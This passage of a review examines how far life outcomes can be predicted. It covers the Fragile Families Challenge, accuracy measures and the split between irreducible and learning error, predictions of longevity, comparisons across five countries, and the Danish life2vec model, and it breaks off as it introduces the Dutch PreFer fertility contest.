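# Evidence on intrinsic limits to predicting social and political outcomes

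## What does it mean to say that a social outcome cannot be predicted?

Social prediction is the use of information from before an event to state how a person's life, a cultural product or a political dispute will turn out. Banks do it when they decide whom to lend to, and judges do it when they decide whom to release before trial. Social scientists do it to test how much their theories explain. These predictions are often far less accurate than the amount of data behind them would suggest. Researchers are increasingly studying whether better data and methods would remove the errors, or whether some errors are unavoidable for any predictor.

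In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) describe a boy they call Charles. His family is part of a survey that has followed thousands of American children since their birth around 2000. By the time the children were nine, the survey had collected 12,942 variables on them, their parents, their homes and their schools. An algorithm used these data to predict that Charles would have a grade average of 3.15 at fifteen, on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. The algorithm was the most accurate one to come out of the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition in which hundreds of researchers worked on the same data.

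The algorithm may have made poor use of the survey data, in which case more children to learn from, or a better method, would have brought the prediction closer. Or the survey may have contained nothing that could have pointed to 1.75. Interviewers later learned that Charles had taken his online classes that term in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it. None of this had happened when he was nine. An interview can more or less settle which explanation is right for one child, but for a whole population, researchers need a way to measure accuracy and to divide the error by source.

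### Measures of accuracy

Most of the studies in this field report R². It sets a model's squared errors on holdout data (cases kept from the model during training) against those of a much duller rule, which guesses the training average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average. A model that has picked up spurious patterns can score below 0. The best R² for grades in the Challenge was 0.19.

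For a yes-or-no outcome, the model gives a probability and the outcome counts as 1 or 0. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* that R² also works for yes-or-no outcomes. It is then the Brier score rescaled so that always predicting the overall rate scores 0.

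AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases by risk. It is the probability that a random case where the event occurred has a higher predicted risk than a random case where it did not, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Halving every predicted risk would leave AUC unchanged but ruin calibration, which is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, the event occurs in about 30% of the cases given a 30% risk.

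The F1 score, which researchers favour for rare events, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted events that occurred) and recall (the share of actual events that the model predicted). It requires yes-or-no predictions, so someone has to choose a probability cut-off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures on two criteria: whether the true probabilities earn the best expected score, and whether the measure properly accounts for the relative seriousness of different mistakes. F1 is the only measure that fails both. It also varies with how common the event is, so F1 scores from populations with different event rates are not directly comparable.

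Skill, finally, is the improvement over a simple benchmark. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where a complicated model has to beat rules such as "tomorrow will be like today". Cantrell and colleagues define skill as the R² of their best procedure minus the R² of a regression on a single variable. A model can be accurate but have hardly any skill if a crude rule already predicts the outcome well.

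### What "irreducible" means

Suppose that two hundred children had identical entries for every variable in the survey up to age nine. Their grades at fifteen would still differ. An algorithm that sees only those entries has to make the same prediction for all of them, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their mean grade. The spread of their grades around that mean remains, however good the algorithm. Lundberg and colleagues call the average of this spread, over all such groups, irreducible error. A real algorithm does not know the group means and has to estimate them, and the average squared gap between its predictions and the true means is learning error. The two add up exactly:

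expected squared error = average variance of the outcome among people with identical features + average squared gap between the prediction and those people's mean outcome

There is no third term, because within each group the children above the mean offset those below it, and the cross-product averages to zero.

An R² of 0.19 means that 81% of the squared error from guessing the average remains. The score does not separate learning error from irreducible error, and the two have different remedies. Data on more children would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking more questions about each child would reduce irreducible error, but might well increase learning error, because the number of possible combinations of answers grows exponentially with the number of questions.

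Error is irreducible only for a given set of features, outcome and population. If someone had asked Charles at fifteen where he did his schoolwork, the answer would have removed part of the error that had counted as irreducible in his case. On average, a new feature can only lower irreducible error or leave it unchanged, though it can raise the uncertainty for particular cases. In an example from *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on machine-learning classifiers, a few features of a flat may put its chance of selling near zero, and learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse can then push the chance towards one half.

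Writers on uncertainty use an older distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which is due to chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty, which is due to what the predictor does not know. Machine-learning papers often equate aleatory uncertainty with irreducible error and epistemic uncertainty with learning error. *JUCAL* treats uncertainty as aleatory if more cases cannot reduce it but more features can. Under that definition Charles's basement is a matter of chance, though it plainly was not in the everyday sense, since his mother could have explained it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses a diagram to show that whether uncertainty counts as aleatory can depend on the features used: two classes of points overlap when plotted on one feature but separate cleanly once a second is added. The paper concludes that the two kinds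 of uncertainty are not absolute notions.

So a claim about a "limit" to prediction may concern one of three things. It may concern the data that researchers have today, such as a survey that stops at age nine. It may concern any data that anyone could obtain in practice, which would include a survey during the term when Charles went downstairs but not a record of every event in every cell of his body. Or it may concern prediction in principle, by an intellect like the one Laplace imagined in 1814, which knows every force and position in nature and is uncertain of nothing. Evidence for the first kind of limit is fairly easy to find, but it does not establish either of the others.

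Two recent commentaries on the Fragile Families Challenge interpret its low scores differently, but both can be right because they concern different limits. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, interprets the scores as a sign of structural constraints, because many unobserved random shocks occur between the survey and the outcome and lower the theoretical ceiling on prediction. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the scores do not show life outcomes to be inherently unpredictable, since larger samples and more informative features might improve predictions. Shocks after age nine limit how well anyone can predict outcomes from data that end at nine, but that limit does not apply to predictions from data that run to fourteen.

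### Low accuracy with full knowledge of the risks

The ceiling on predictive accuracy can be low even when a predictor uses everything that could be known. Suppose that, in a group of 600 people, half have a 10% risk of losing their job this year and half have a 30% risk, so about 30 of the first 300 and 90 of the other 300 will lose it. Suppose also that a predictor has each person's exact risk, and that only chance determines which people in each half lose their jobs.

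When a person's true risk is p and the prediction is also p, the expected squared error is p × (1 − p). This is 0.09 for the low-risk half and 0.21 for the high-risk half, or 0.15 on average. Predicting the overall rate of 20% for everybody would give 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so R² is 1 − 0.15/0.16, or about 0.06. AUC is about 0.66. No predictor could do better, because learning error is zero, even though these scores would usually be considered poor. The predictions are also useful, because one group faces three times the risk of the other. An employment office with places for 300 people on a training course would know whom to invite.

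Suppose instead that the high-risk half contains 100 people with a 70% risk and 200 with a 10% risk, and that an unrecorded feature distinguishes them. The group still loses 90 jobs, so the earlier predictions of its average were correct, but the ceiling on prediction is much higher than it seemed.

| What the predictor states | Brier score | R² | AUC | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for everybody | 0.16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
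| 10% or 30% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 10% or 70%, using the unrecorded feature | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

All three predictors are perfectly calibrated, so a check of calibration would not reveal which of them is missing something.

A person's estimated risk depends on which group they are compared with, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Dawid, in *On Individual Risk* (2014), asks what "the risk" is that a man named Sam will die within a year. One can count deaths among people who match Sam on age, on age and smoking, or on many other traits, and each choice gives a different number. Roth and colleagues, in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), argue that nobody can measure an individual probability, only the average outcome in a sufficiently large group. Data can prove a model wrong when its predictions for some group miss that group's average,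 but passing such tests does not prove that the model has found each person's true risk. The example simply assumed that "beyond them there is only chance", which is hard to establish for a real population.

### Estimating a ceiling

Researchers have nonetheless found several ways to estimate how much accuracy a task allows:

- Agreement among unlike models: very different methods reach the same accuracy and miss the same people.
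- Learning curves: researchers retrain a model on ever larger samples and watch where its accuracy levels off.
- Simulation of known chance: they create an artificial population in which measured odds decide the outcome, and see how well a model can do there.
- Reruns of the same process: they start it many times from the same conditions and record how far the results diverge.
- Repeated identical cases: they collect many responses to exactly the same situation and measure the spread.

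Some kinds of evidence for a limit on prediction are stronger than others. Different methods can agree because they all miss the same pattern, and a learning curve can flatten because the model is too rigid to use more data. A simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions about chance. Comparing outcomes across repeated identical cases comes closest to measuring the limit directly, because irreducible error is defined as the variation in outcomes that remains when the inputs are the same.

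Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, built a measure on this idea. They begin from the observation that 55% accuracy would be a striking success in predicting whether a stock will rise from its past returns, and a dismal failure in predicting the motion of the Earth. To judge a theory one has to know the best achievable score as well as the actual one. Where the same case recurs often enough, a lookup table supplies it: for each distinct case, record the average response in the training data and use that as the prediction. Completeness is then the share of the possible improvement that a theory delivers:

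completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) ÷ (error of the naive rule − error of the lookup table)

One of their tests used 8,906 answers from 179 students, who stated the smallest sure payment they would take in place of each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule, which predicts the lottery's expected value, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard psychological account of choice under risk, reduced this to 67.38. The lookup table's error was 65.58, so the theory was 95% complete. The remaining error is large because people value the same lottery differently, and no rule that uses only the prizes and odds can predict who will give which answer.

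A second test had the opposite result. The researchers asked people online to make up strings of eight coin flips that would pass for random, then tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. There are 128 possible openings, and with 21,975 strings each opening occurred well over a hundred times. Always predicting a 50% chance of heads gives an error of 0.25. The better of two psychological models reached 0.2492 and the lookup table 0.2441, so the model was only 14% complete. Even the table's R² is just over 0.02. Most of the variation in the eighth flip could not be predicted from the first seven, and existing theories missed most of the small part that could.

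The ceiling on accuracy rose when the predictions used more information about the subjects. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the lottery subjects into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries and made a separate prediction table for each group. The error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, though the data were split somewhat differently. Completeness also varies with the cases a researcher picks. One model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another.

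The method has limited use, however, because it requires many responses to the same case, and with 12,942 features hardly any two children are the same. Other estimators rely on assumptions instead, and these can greatly affect the result. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation Based on Instance-Level Fano Bounds* (2026) estimates how well any program could label the emotions in short texts, given that human readers disagree about them. For the same error rate, its index of how close a program came to the ceiling ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on the estimator, so a ceiling reported as a single number is somewhat suspect. The only firm conclusion was that at least about a third of the error was irreducible.

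### Is the ceiling unknowable?

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object to any fixed division of error into reducible and irreducible parts. Error that counts as irreducible today includes error from unmeasured features, badly measured features and outcomes, and models with the wrong form. All of this error is epistemic, and research is reducing it at different speeds depending on the source. Only the error that would remain with perfect features, perfect measurement and the true function is aleatory. Nobody can know how close present accuracy is to that limit, because nobody can tell what data will become collectible or how strong algorithms will become. Yan and Rahal suggest that life trajectories may one day be "trivial to predict", and that until then researchers should make only tentative claims about how predictable outcomes are with current data and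 technology.

Yan and Rahal's warning about language is sound. The job-loss example shows that a correct model of the recorded risks can seem to have reached the limit of prediction when better prediction is still possible. The warning has less force as an objection to Lundberg and colleagues, whom Yan and Rahal cite as their example, because Lundberg and colleagues already define irreducible error relative to a task and state that it falls when the task changes. For a fixed set of features, predictive accuracy has a definite ceiling, and the lottery experiment shows that researchers can sometimes estimate it rather well, but nobody can determine in advance the ceiling for all possible information.

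Evidence can still help locate that final ceiling. Any accuracy that a model achieves on fresh cases is a lower bound, and knowledge of how an outcome comes about can supply an upper bound, at least for practical purposes. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) simulated the chances of conception and pregnancy loss to estimate how well anyone could predict who will have a child within three years. They concede that a better understanding of biology might explain some of what they treated as chance. But the necessary data would include events in single cells and single monthly cycles, which researchers will probably never have for a population, and they call the resulting error "likely irreducible in practice". Yan and Rahal are co-authors of the paper.

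Another problem with the strong form of the argument is that no failure could count against it. However many teams fail, and however much data they have, someone can always say that the decisive feature is still unmeasured. The argument is therefore a good reason not to declare an outcome unpredictable in principle, but it gives no reason to expect accuracy to rise. Whether accuracy will rise is an empirical question, and Yan and Rahal themselves propose the right kind of study, in which researchers vary the information and record how quickly each type of error shrinks. For grades at age fifteen, the score of 0.19 shows only that the best possible score with that survey's data is at least 0.19. Other people would have to try other methods on the same data to show how much higher it might be.

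## How well can people's lives be predicted from years of survey data?

The prediction for Charles came from a test of how well anyone could predict life outcomes using the survey he was part of. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe how 160 teams received the same data, predicted the same six outcomes and had their entries scored on the same unseen families. Poor results from 160 teams are harder to attribute to the teams' own mistakes than poor results from one.

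### The Fragile Families Challenge

The survey recruited families in large American cities and over-sampled births outside marriage, because its designers wanted to understand families formed by unmarried parents. Interviewers spoke to the families at the birth and again when the child was one, three, five, nine and fifteen. By the time the child was nine, they were interviewing the mother, the father, the child and the child's teacher. On home visits they also tested the child's vocabulary and reading, measured height and weight, and recorded the condition of the home and neighbourhood. Researchers had already published more than 750 articles from these data, so the variables cover much of what social scientists think matters in a childhood. The organisers left out genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy.

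The organizers ran the contest in 2017, when the interviews at age fifteen were complete but outside researchers had not yet seen them. Half of the 4,242 families went into the training data, for which teams could see both the background variables and the six outcomes. An eighth was used to rank entries publicly during the contest. The remaining three-eighths were the holdout data, which nobody could check predictions against until the end. This precaution mattered because some entries fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored close to zero on the holdout data.

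| Outcome at age fifteen | How the survey measured it | Best R² |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | Caregiver's answers to 11 questions about hunger, unpaid bills, lost housing and similar troubles | 0.23 |
| Grade average | Child's report of the latest grades in four subjects | 0.19 |
| Grit | Child's agreement with four statements about effort and finishing things | 0.06 |
| Eviction | Caregiver's report of eviction for non-payment since the child was nine | 0.05 |
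| Job training | Caregiver's report of taking part in job training | 0.05 |
| Layoff | Caregiver's report of a layoff since the child was nine | 0.03 |

Even the better scores are less impressive in ordinary units. Predicting the average grade for every child gives a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 0.65 grade points, and the winning model reduced this to about 0.59.

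Salganik and colleagues also built a benchmark, an ordinary regression on only four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, marital status and education. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The benchmark did only slightly worse than the best entry for each outcome, and better than many of the others.

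The task was also easier than real forecasting, because the teams trained their models on data from other children in the same cohort whose outcomes at fifteen were already known. Someone trying to predict Charles's grades when he was nine would have had to use data from older children and assume that schools and families had not changed in the meantime.

### Why every team missed the same families

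The entries used very different methods, from hand-picked regressions to large collections of decision trees, but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, so combining entries helped little. All the teams predicted most families fairly well and failed on the same few. The size of an error therefore depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. The hardest cases were children with unusually high or low grades and families that experienced an eviction or a layoff.

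This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems that these families were unpredictable. Suppose that all the teams predict a grade average between 2.7 and 3.1 for two children. If one child reports 2.9, no team's squared error exceeds 0.04. If the other reports 1.5, every team's squared error is between 1.44 and 2.56. The error depends far more on the child than on the team. This will happen whenever all the predictions are close to the average, whether because nothing better is possible or because every team was too cautious.

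Only 1,165 of the 2,121 training families had a usable grade average, and with 12,942 variables, a great many will seem related to grades by chance. Sensible methods guard against this by pulling their predictions towards the average. A regression and a collection of decision trees can then agree closely while both miss patterns that would be plain in data on 100,000 children. The Challenge more or less rules out a poor choice of method as the explanation for the low scores, but all the methods may share learning error because they had too few families to learn from.

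Another problem is that about 73% of the cells in the table of background variables were empty. Many of these gaps are harmless because interviewers skip questions that don't apply, but missed interviews account for about 17% of all cells. Several teams tried elaborate ways of filling the gaps and gained little over simple ones, though no method can recover an answer that is unrelated to the rest of the data. Families who had dropped out by the time their child was fifteen had no outcomes to score, so the results describe only those who stayed. Nobody knows whether outcomes for the other families would have been easier or harder to predict.

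The outcomes are also measured with error. Fifteen-year-olds reported their own grades to an interviewer, and a child who misremembers a C as a B adds an error that no one could predict from information collected at age nine. The maximum accuracy for predicting reported grades is therefore probably somewhat lower than for predicting the grades in school records.

Salganik and colleagues caution that their results cover only six outcomes, one set of variables and one group of people. Within those limits, the Challenge shows fairly convincingly how well skilled people can predict the outcomes using data from about two thousand training families, but it cannot show how well they could do so if the survey had asked two hundred thousand families the same questions.

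### 484 outcomes from the same children

The organisers included eviction, layoff and job training among their six outcomes because they planned to study the later effects of these events, and abrupt, unexpected events are the most useful for that purpose. Most of a child's life might therefore be easier to predict than the Challenge suggested. Cantrell and colleagues tested this by trying to predict hundreds of the outcomes the survey recorded at age fifteen.

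They started with 1,616 variables and added 41 composite scores, each computed from several answers, and two outcomes from the Challenge. They then removed 1,175 variables that would have been hard to compare with the rest, including several hundred questions that interviewers asked only some families. This left 484 outcomes, ranging from whether the child had taken honours courses to whether the inside of the home was dark.

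For each outcome, their program fitted up to 15,160 models. It tried every combination of two ways of rescaling the data, ten ways of selecting between 1 and 50 predictors, and 17 types of model, with many different settings. When thousands of models are compared on one set of families, the best score is partly due to luck and overstates how well that model predicts. To avoid this, the researchers divided the families into five parts, chose the best model using four of them and scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

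The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The low scores do not seem to be due to a poor automatic procedure, because it roughly matched the best of the 160 teams on the five outcomes that had also been in the Challenge.

Some outcomes were much more predictable than others:

| Outcome at age fifteen | R² of the chosen model | R² of a one-variable model |
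|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height (measured) | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Child's weight | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor has diagnosed the child with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Most of these conditions last. Children who are heavy at nine tend to be heavy at fifteen, many couples who are married when the child is nine are still married six years later, and a child with asthma at fifteen may well have been diagnosed by nine. For household income, a single variable did as well as the best result from the whole search.

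Height is only an apparent exception. The complex procedure had a skill of 0.29 over the one-variable model, but the program had automatically chosen the child's sex as that variable. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height at age nine relative to other children, the two-variable model reached 0.62, the same as the complex procedure.

Across all outcomes, the median skill was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was still only 0.06. For 31% of the outcomes, the one-variable model beat the chosen one, although it was among the models the program could have chosen. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the best model from so little data. If so, the procedure predicted those outcomes less accurately than the same data allowed, and part of the remaining error was learning error.

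Outcomes about parents were more predictable than outcomes about the child, with a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02. The survey had already asked parents many of the same questions, but had not asked the children at age nine about things like grade averages or dating history. This does not seem to fully explain the difference, which remained when the researchers looked separately at outcomes with and without an earlier measurement. Adults' lives may be more settled, but the study cannot separate that explanation from other differences between the two sets of questions. Predictability varied less by topic than one might expect. Of 41 topics, only height and weight, and a category consisting of a single rating of skin colour, were clearly more predictable than the rest.

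### Why scales do better than single answers

Scales had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the other outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues had expected scales to be more predictable. A girl who usually gets good marks may still get a B in English one term because of a bad week or a strict teacher, but averaging her marks across subjects partly cancels out such accidents.

The effect can be large. Suppose that each answer reflects a lasting condition plus an accident, and that the accidents are independent of one another and of everything in the earlier data. Let V be the variance of the condition, N the variance of the accidents, and r the share of V that the earlier data can predict. For an average of k answers, the best possible R² is then:

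R² = r × V ÷ (V + N/k)

If r is 0.2 and N is three times V, the ceiling for a single answer is 0.05. For an average of 11 answers, it is about 0.16, even though the families and predictors are the same.

Material hardship, the most predictable outcome in the Challenge, is an average of 11 answers, one of which concerns eviction. The best score for eviction alone was only 0.05. Averaging may explain part of this gap, but the two outcomes also differ in other ways. Averaging also cannot help when there is little to predict. Grit is an average of four answers, and its best score was 0.06.

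The formula also shows that some irreducible error has little to do with how much chance affects people's lives. Random variation in a single answer is irreducible for anyone trying to predict that answer, but researchers can remove much of it by asking more questions in the age-fifteen survey.

### How far the 484 scores can be trusted

The study used only 2,121 families, half of the full sample, and trained each model on four-fifths of them. The researchers kept the other half for a final check and plan to report results for the full sample later. Using more families should reduce learning error, but it is unclear by how much.

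The 15,160 models also left some approaches untested. The program ranked predictors by how strongly each one alone was associated with the outcome, and passed at most 50 to the models. A predictor that matters only in combination with another (such as a strict school that helps some children and harms others) could therefore be dropped before any model could use it. The methods were all standard ones from public software libraries. Cantrell and colleagues mention newer tools, such as TabPFN, a model already trained on many different prediction tasks with tables of data, but say it is an open question how well it would perform on the survey.

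The models also had to predict six years ahead, from age nine to age fifteen, and a lot can happen to a family in that time. Social services often need predictions for only the next few weeks or months, and low scores over six years do not imply low scores over these shorter periods. The test was easier in another respect, because the models learned from children in the same cohort as the children whose outcomes they predicted, as in the Challenge.

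These objections cast more doubt on the study's estimate of the limit on prediction than on its comparisons between outcomes. The same procedure, with similar data, scored 0.53 for household income and zero for about a third of the outcomes. A small sample and standard methods may well lower all the scores, but they do not easily explain a difference that large.

### Length of life

Predicting death avoids at least one of these problems, because the outcome is not self-reported. In *The limits of predicting individual-level longevity*, Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues (2026) tested 12 statistical and machine-learning models with more than 150 predictors on data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. The models were about equally accurate. They ranked people fairly well by their risk of dying but left most of the variation in individual lifespans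 unexplained. Habits, health history and finances were among the most useful predictors. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's summary of the work, *Individual-Level Mortality Predictions* (2026), reports that machine learning did not significantly improve on classical methods.

Predictions were less accurate for men, non-Hispanic Black people and people with little education. People in these groups were also worse at predicting their own lifespans. The lower accuracy may mean that chance plays a larger role in their lives, or that the survey omits more of what affects them.

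Age accounts for much of the good ranking. A model given only the ages of two people, say 85 and 60, will usually be right about which is more likely to die soon. Breen and Seltzer (2026) point out in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* that age was by far the strongest predictor in the work of Badolato and colleagues. To see what social circumstances add, Breen and Seltzer studied 121,000 American men born in 1910. The 1940 census recorded each man's education, income, occupation, race, housing and marital status at about age 30, and Social Security records gave his age at death.

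Men with college degrees lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling. But the best model, a weighted combination of several algorithms, had an R² of only 0.013, and nearly all its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. In *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, a shorter account of the work, Breen and Seltzer compare the three-year gap between the groups with a spread of more than 25 years within each group. Some graduates died in their late sixties, and others lived past 95.

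A three-year gap in average age at death between two groups is a serious inequality, but it is almost useless for predicting when a particular person will die. Suppose the groups are of equal size. Each group's average is then 1.5 years from the overall average, so the difference between groups contributes 1.5², or 2.25, to the variance in age at death. If ages at death within each group have a standard deviation of eight years, individual differences contribute 8², or 64. Knowing a person's group therefore gives an R² of 2.25 ÷ 66.25, or about 0.03.

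The same arithmetic helps explain how 750 articles can have produced understanding if the data they used predict so poorly, a question Salganik and colleagues raise about their own field. One answer they consider is that description and causal research can yield understanding without accurate prediction of individuals. For the men born in 1910, for example, a demographer can know the effect of schooling on average lifespan quite precisely and still be unable to predict when any one man will die.

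Sample size is a much weaker objection here than it was for the Challenge. The model was trained on data from about 90,000 men and used relatively few variables, and other birth years from 1900 to 1920 gave similar results. An R² of 0.013 is therefore probably close to the best that those census variables allow. But the variables contain very little information about the men's lives. The census recorded nothing about smoking, blood pressure or anything that happened after 1940. The death records also cover only 1975 to 2005, so they leave out men who died before their mid-sixties, for whom social circumstances may have mattered more.

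Better information about health would presumably help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Breen and Seltzer cite a study of Medicare claims (bills for older Americans' medical treatment) in which even the people at highest risk had less than a 25% chance of dying within a year. They also cite a simulation by the demographer James Vaupel, who assumed that children inherit their frailty, or underlying risk of death, directly from their parents. Frailty still explained only 2–5% of the variation in lifespan. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it shows how the job-loss example could apply to death. People could differ in their risk of dying while chance still had a large effect on when each of them died.

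### Five countries

All the studies so far used American data, and the limit on prediction may differ between countries. *Rags or Riches?* (Hastings and Parolin, 2026) combined several machine-learning models to predict how people fared as adults from their childhood circumstances, using comparable long-running surveys from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and South Korea. A conference abstract for the paper reports R² values of up to 0.35 on cases not used to train the models, though the values were often much lower.

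Education was more predictable than economic outcomes. Poverty was far more predictable in the United States than in the other countries, and membership of the top tenth was most predictable in Germany. Upward mobility was the least predictable outcome in every country, perhaps unsurprisingly, since people who move up have by definition done better than their background would suggest.

If childhood predicts poverty better in one country than in another, then predictive accuracy depends partly on how a society works, and changes in schools, wages or benefits could raise or lower it. Sociologists have long treated this kind of predictability as a sign of rigidity, meaning that people's origins largely determine where they end up, so on that view a low R² can be desirable. However, surveys from different countries may still differ in size and quality even after researchers have made them comparable,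 and a better survey can make a country look more rigid than it is.

For the United States, Hastings and Parolin also added race, wealth, parental incarceration and other variables that the five-country comparison lacked, but accuracy improved only slightly. Those variables still describe the home a child grew up in, and information from later in life may improve predictions more. Breen and Seltzer mention a study that used 4,000 variables to predict people's social and economic status in midlife and reached an R² of 0.5, far above anything in the Challenge. That score and the 0.53 for household income make it hard to argue that life outcomes in general are unpredictable. Position in society seems fairly predictable once it has settled, but a layoff, an eviction or the year someone dies is not, at least from surveys and censuses of this kind.

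## Do population registers and language models predict lives better?

Two weaknesses of the survey studies look fixable, at least in some countries. The Fragile Families data covered a few thousand families, with years between interviews, and most of the methods treated each child's answers as an unordered list. Denmark and the Netherlands have register data, administrative records on every resident that go back decades. Transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, can process a long series of events in order. If small samples and crude methods caused most of the error, transformers trained on register data should predict lives far better.

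### How life2vec represents a life

The best-known attempt is life2vec, which Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) describe in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*. They translated Danish records of work and hospital contacts from 2008 to 2015 into an artificial language. Each record becomes a short "sentence" of tokens, the units a language model processes. A salary payment, for example, might become four tokens that stand for banking, the town of Køge, a high income and a manager's job. They divided incomes into 100 levels, each with its own token, and merged the thousands of hospital diagnosis codes into 704 categories.

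Every event carries two time stamps, the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008, so the model can distinguish a hospital visit a week after a job loss from one five years later. An opening sentence gives the person's sex, their month and year of birth, and whether they come from Denmark. A sequence holds at most 2,560 tokens, so longer records lose their earliest events.

Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers hide some of the tokens and train the model to fill them in from the rest of the sequence. In a tenth of cases they also swap events around, and the model has to detect the change. This teaches it which events tend to go together and in what order. By the end of this stage, the model had arranged the 100 income levels from lowest to highest, although they started as arbitrary symbols. In the second stage, the researchers train the model to predict a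 known outcome, such as whether each person died in the four years after the records end.

They gave the same task to several simpler models. The supplement to the journal version, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), reports these scores:

| Model | What it used | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | Events in order | 0.788 | 0.41 |
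| Recurrent neural network (an older kind of sequence model) | Events in order | 0.778 | 0.37 |
| Feed-forward neural network | Counts of each token | 0.768 | 0.34 |
| Logistic regression | Counts of each token | 0.639 | 0.15 |
| Life table | Age and sex | 0.555 | 0.06 |

The Matthews correlation is the correlation between predicted and actual yes-or-no outcomes, so guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Savcisens and colleagues put life2vec's margin over the next-best model at 11%, the relative difference between 0.41 and 0.37. In balanced accuracy, the margin is one percentage point. The feed-forward network was given only how often each token occurred, not the order of events, and it scored within two points of life2vec. So most of the gain over the life table came from detailed records and a flexible model, and treating a life as a text added a little more.

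Richer records did improve the predictions. When the researchers removed the health data and retrained the model, balanced accuracy fell from 0.788 to 0.764. When they also removed details such as occupation and industry, it fell to 0.737.

### What "78% accurate" means

Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that life2vec was more than 78% accurate at predicting death over four years, and many other outlets repeated the figure. The exact figure, 78.8%, is the model's accuracy in an artificial population with equal numbers of deaths and survivors, where guessing scores 50%. It is not the share of people in the test whom the model got right, and the Social Complexity Lab (2023), the research group behind life2vec, published an FAQ to correct such misunderstandings. The people in the test were between 35 and 65, and more than 95% of them survived, so a program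 that predicted survival for everybody would have been over 95% accurate. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers weighted the results as if the test had contained 50,000 deaths and 50,000 survivors.

The other published scores allow a rough estimate of how life2vec performed on the real sample. Random guessing had an F1 score of 0.132, which implies that about 7.6% of the sample counted as deaths. This is above the FAQ's figure of under 5%, perhaps because the scores include a correction for people whose fate is unknown, such as emigrants. At that rate, life2vec's balanced accuracy of 0.788 and F1 score of 0.443 together imply that it caught about 69% of the deaths and wrongly flagged about 12% of the survivors.

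About one in three of the people life2vec flagged would then have died within four years, compared with one in thirteen in the whole sample. It would have been right for about 87% of people, while predicting that everyone survives would have been right for 92%. That prediction can't identify anyone at risk, so life2vec is plainly more useful in practice. But a one-in-three chance of dying is a risk estimate like those insurers have long used, and it leaves most of the uncertainty about any one person unresolved.

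The model was also better at predicting deaths soon after the records ended than deaths in later years. Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died although the model had ranked them among the most likely to survive. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack, and the researchers would not expect these deaths to be predictable from work and hospital records.

Savcisens and colleagues contrast their results with the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe as suggesting practical upper limits on prediction. They write that accurate individual predictions are possible with detailed enough data. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that life2vec beat other models on the same Danish records. It predicted a different outcome from the Challenge, in a different country, for adults instead of children, so predicting death well in Denmark does not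 disprove a limit on predicting American teenagers' grades from a survey. The researchers also did not estimate a ceiling for their own task. A fairer test would compare registers with surveys, and transformers with older methods, on the same outcome.

### The Dutch contest to predict births

That test, PreFer ("Predicting Fertility"), took place in the Netherlands in 2024. Using data up to the end of 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues wanted to compare "long" data, which cover many people, with "wide" data, which cover many topics (*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data*, 2024).

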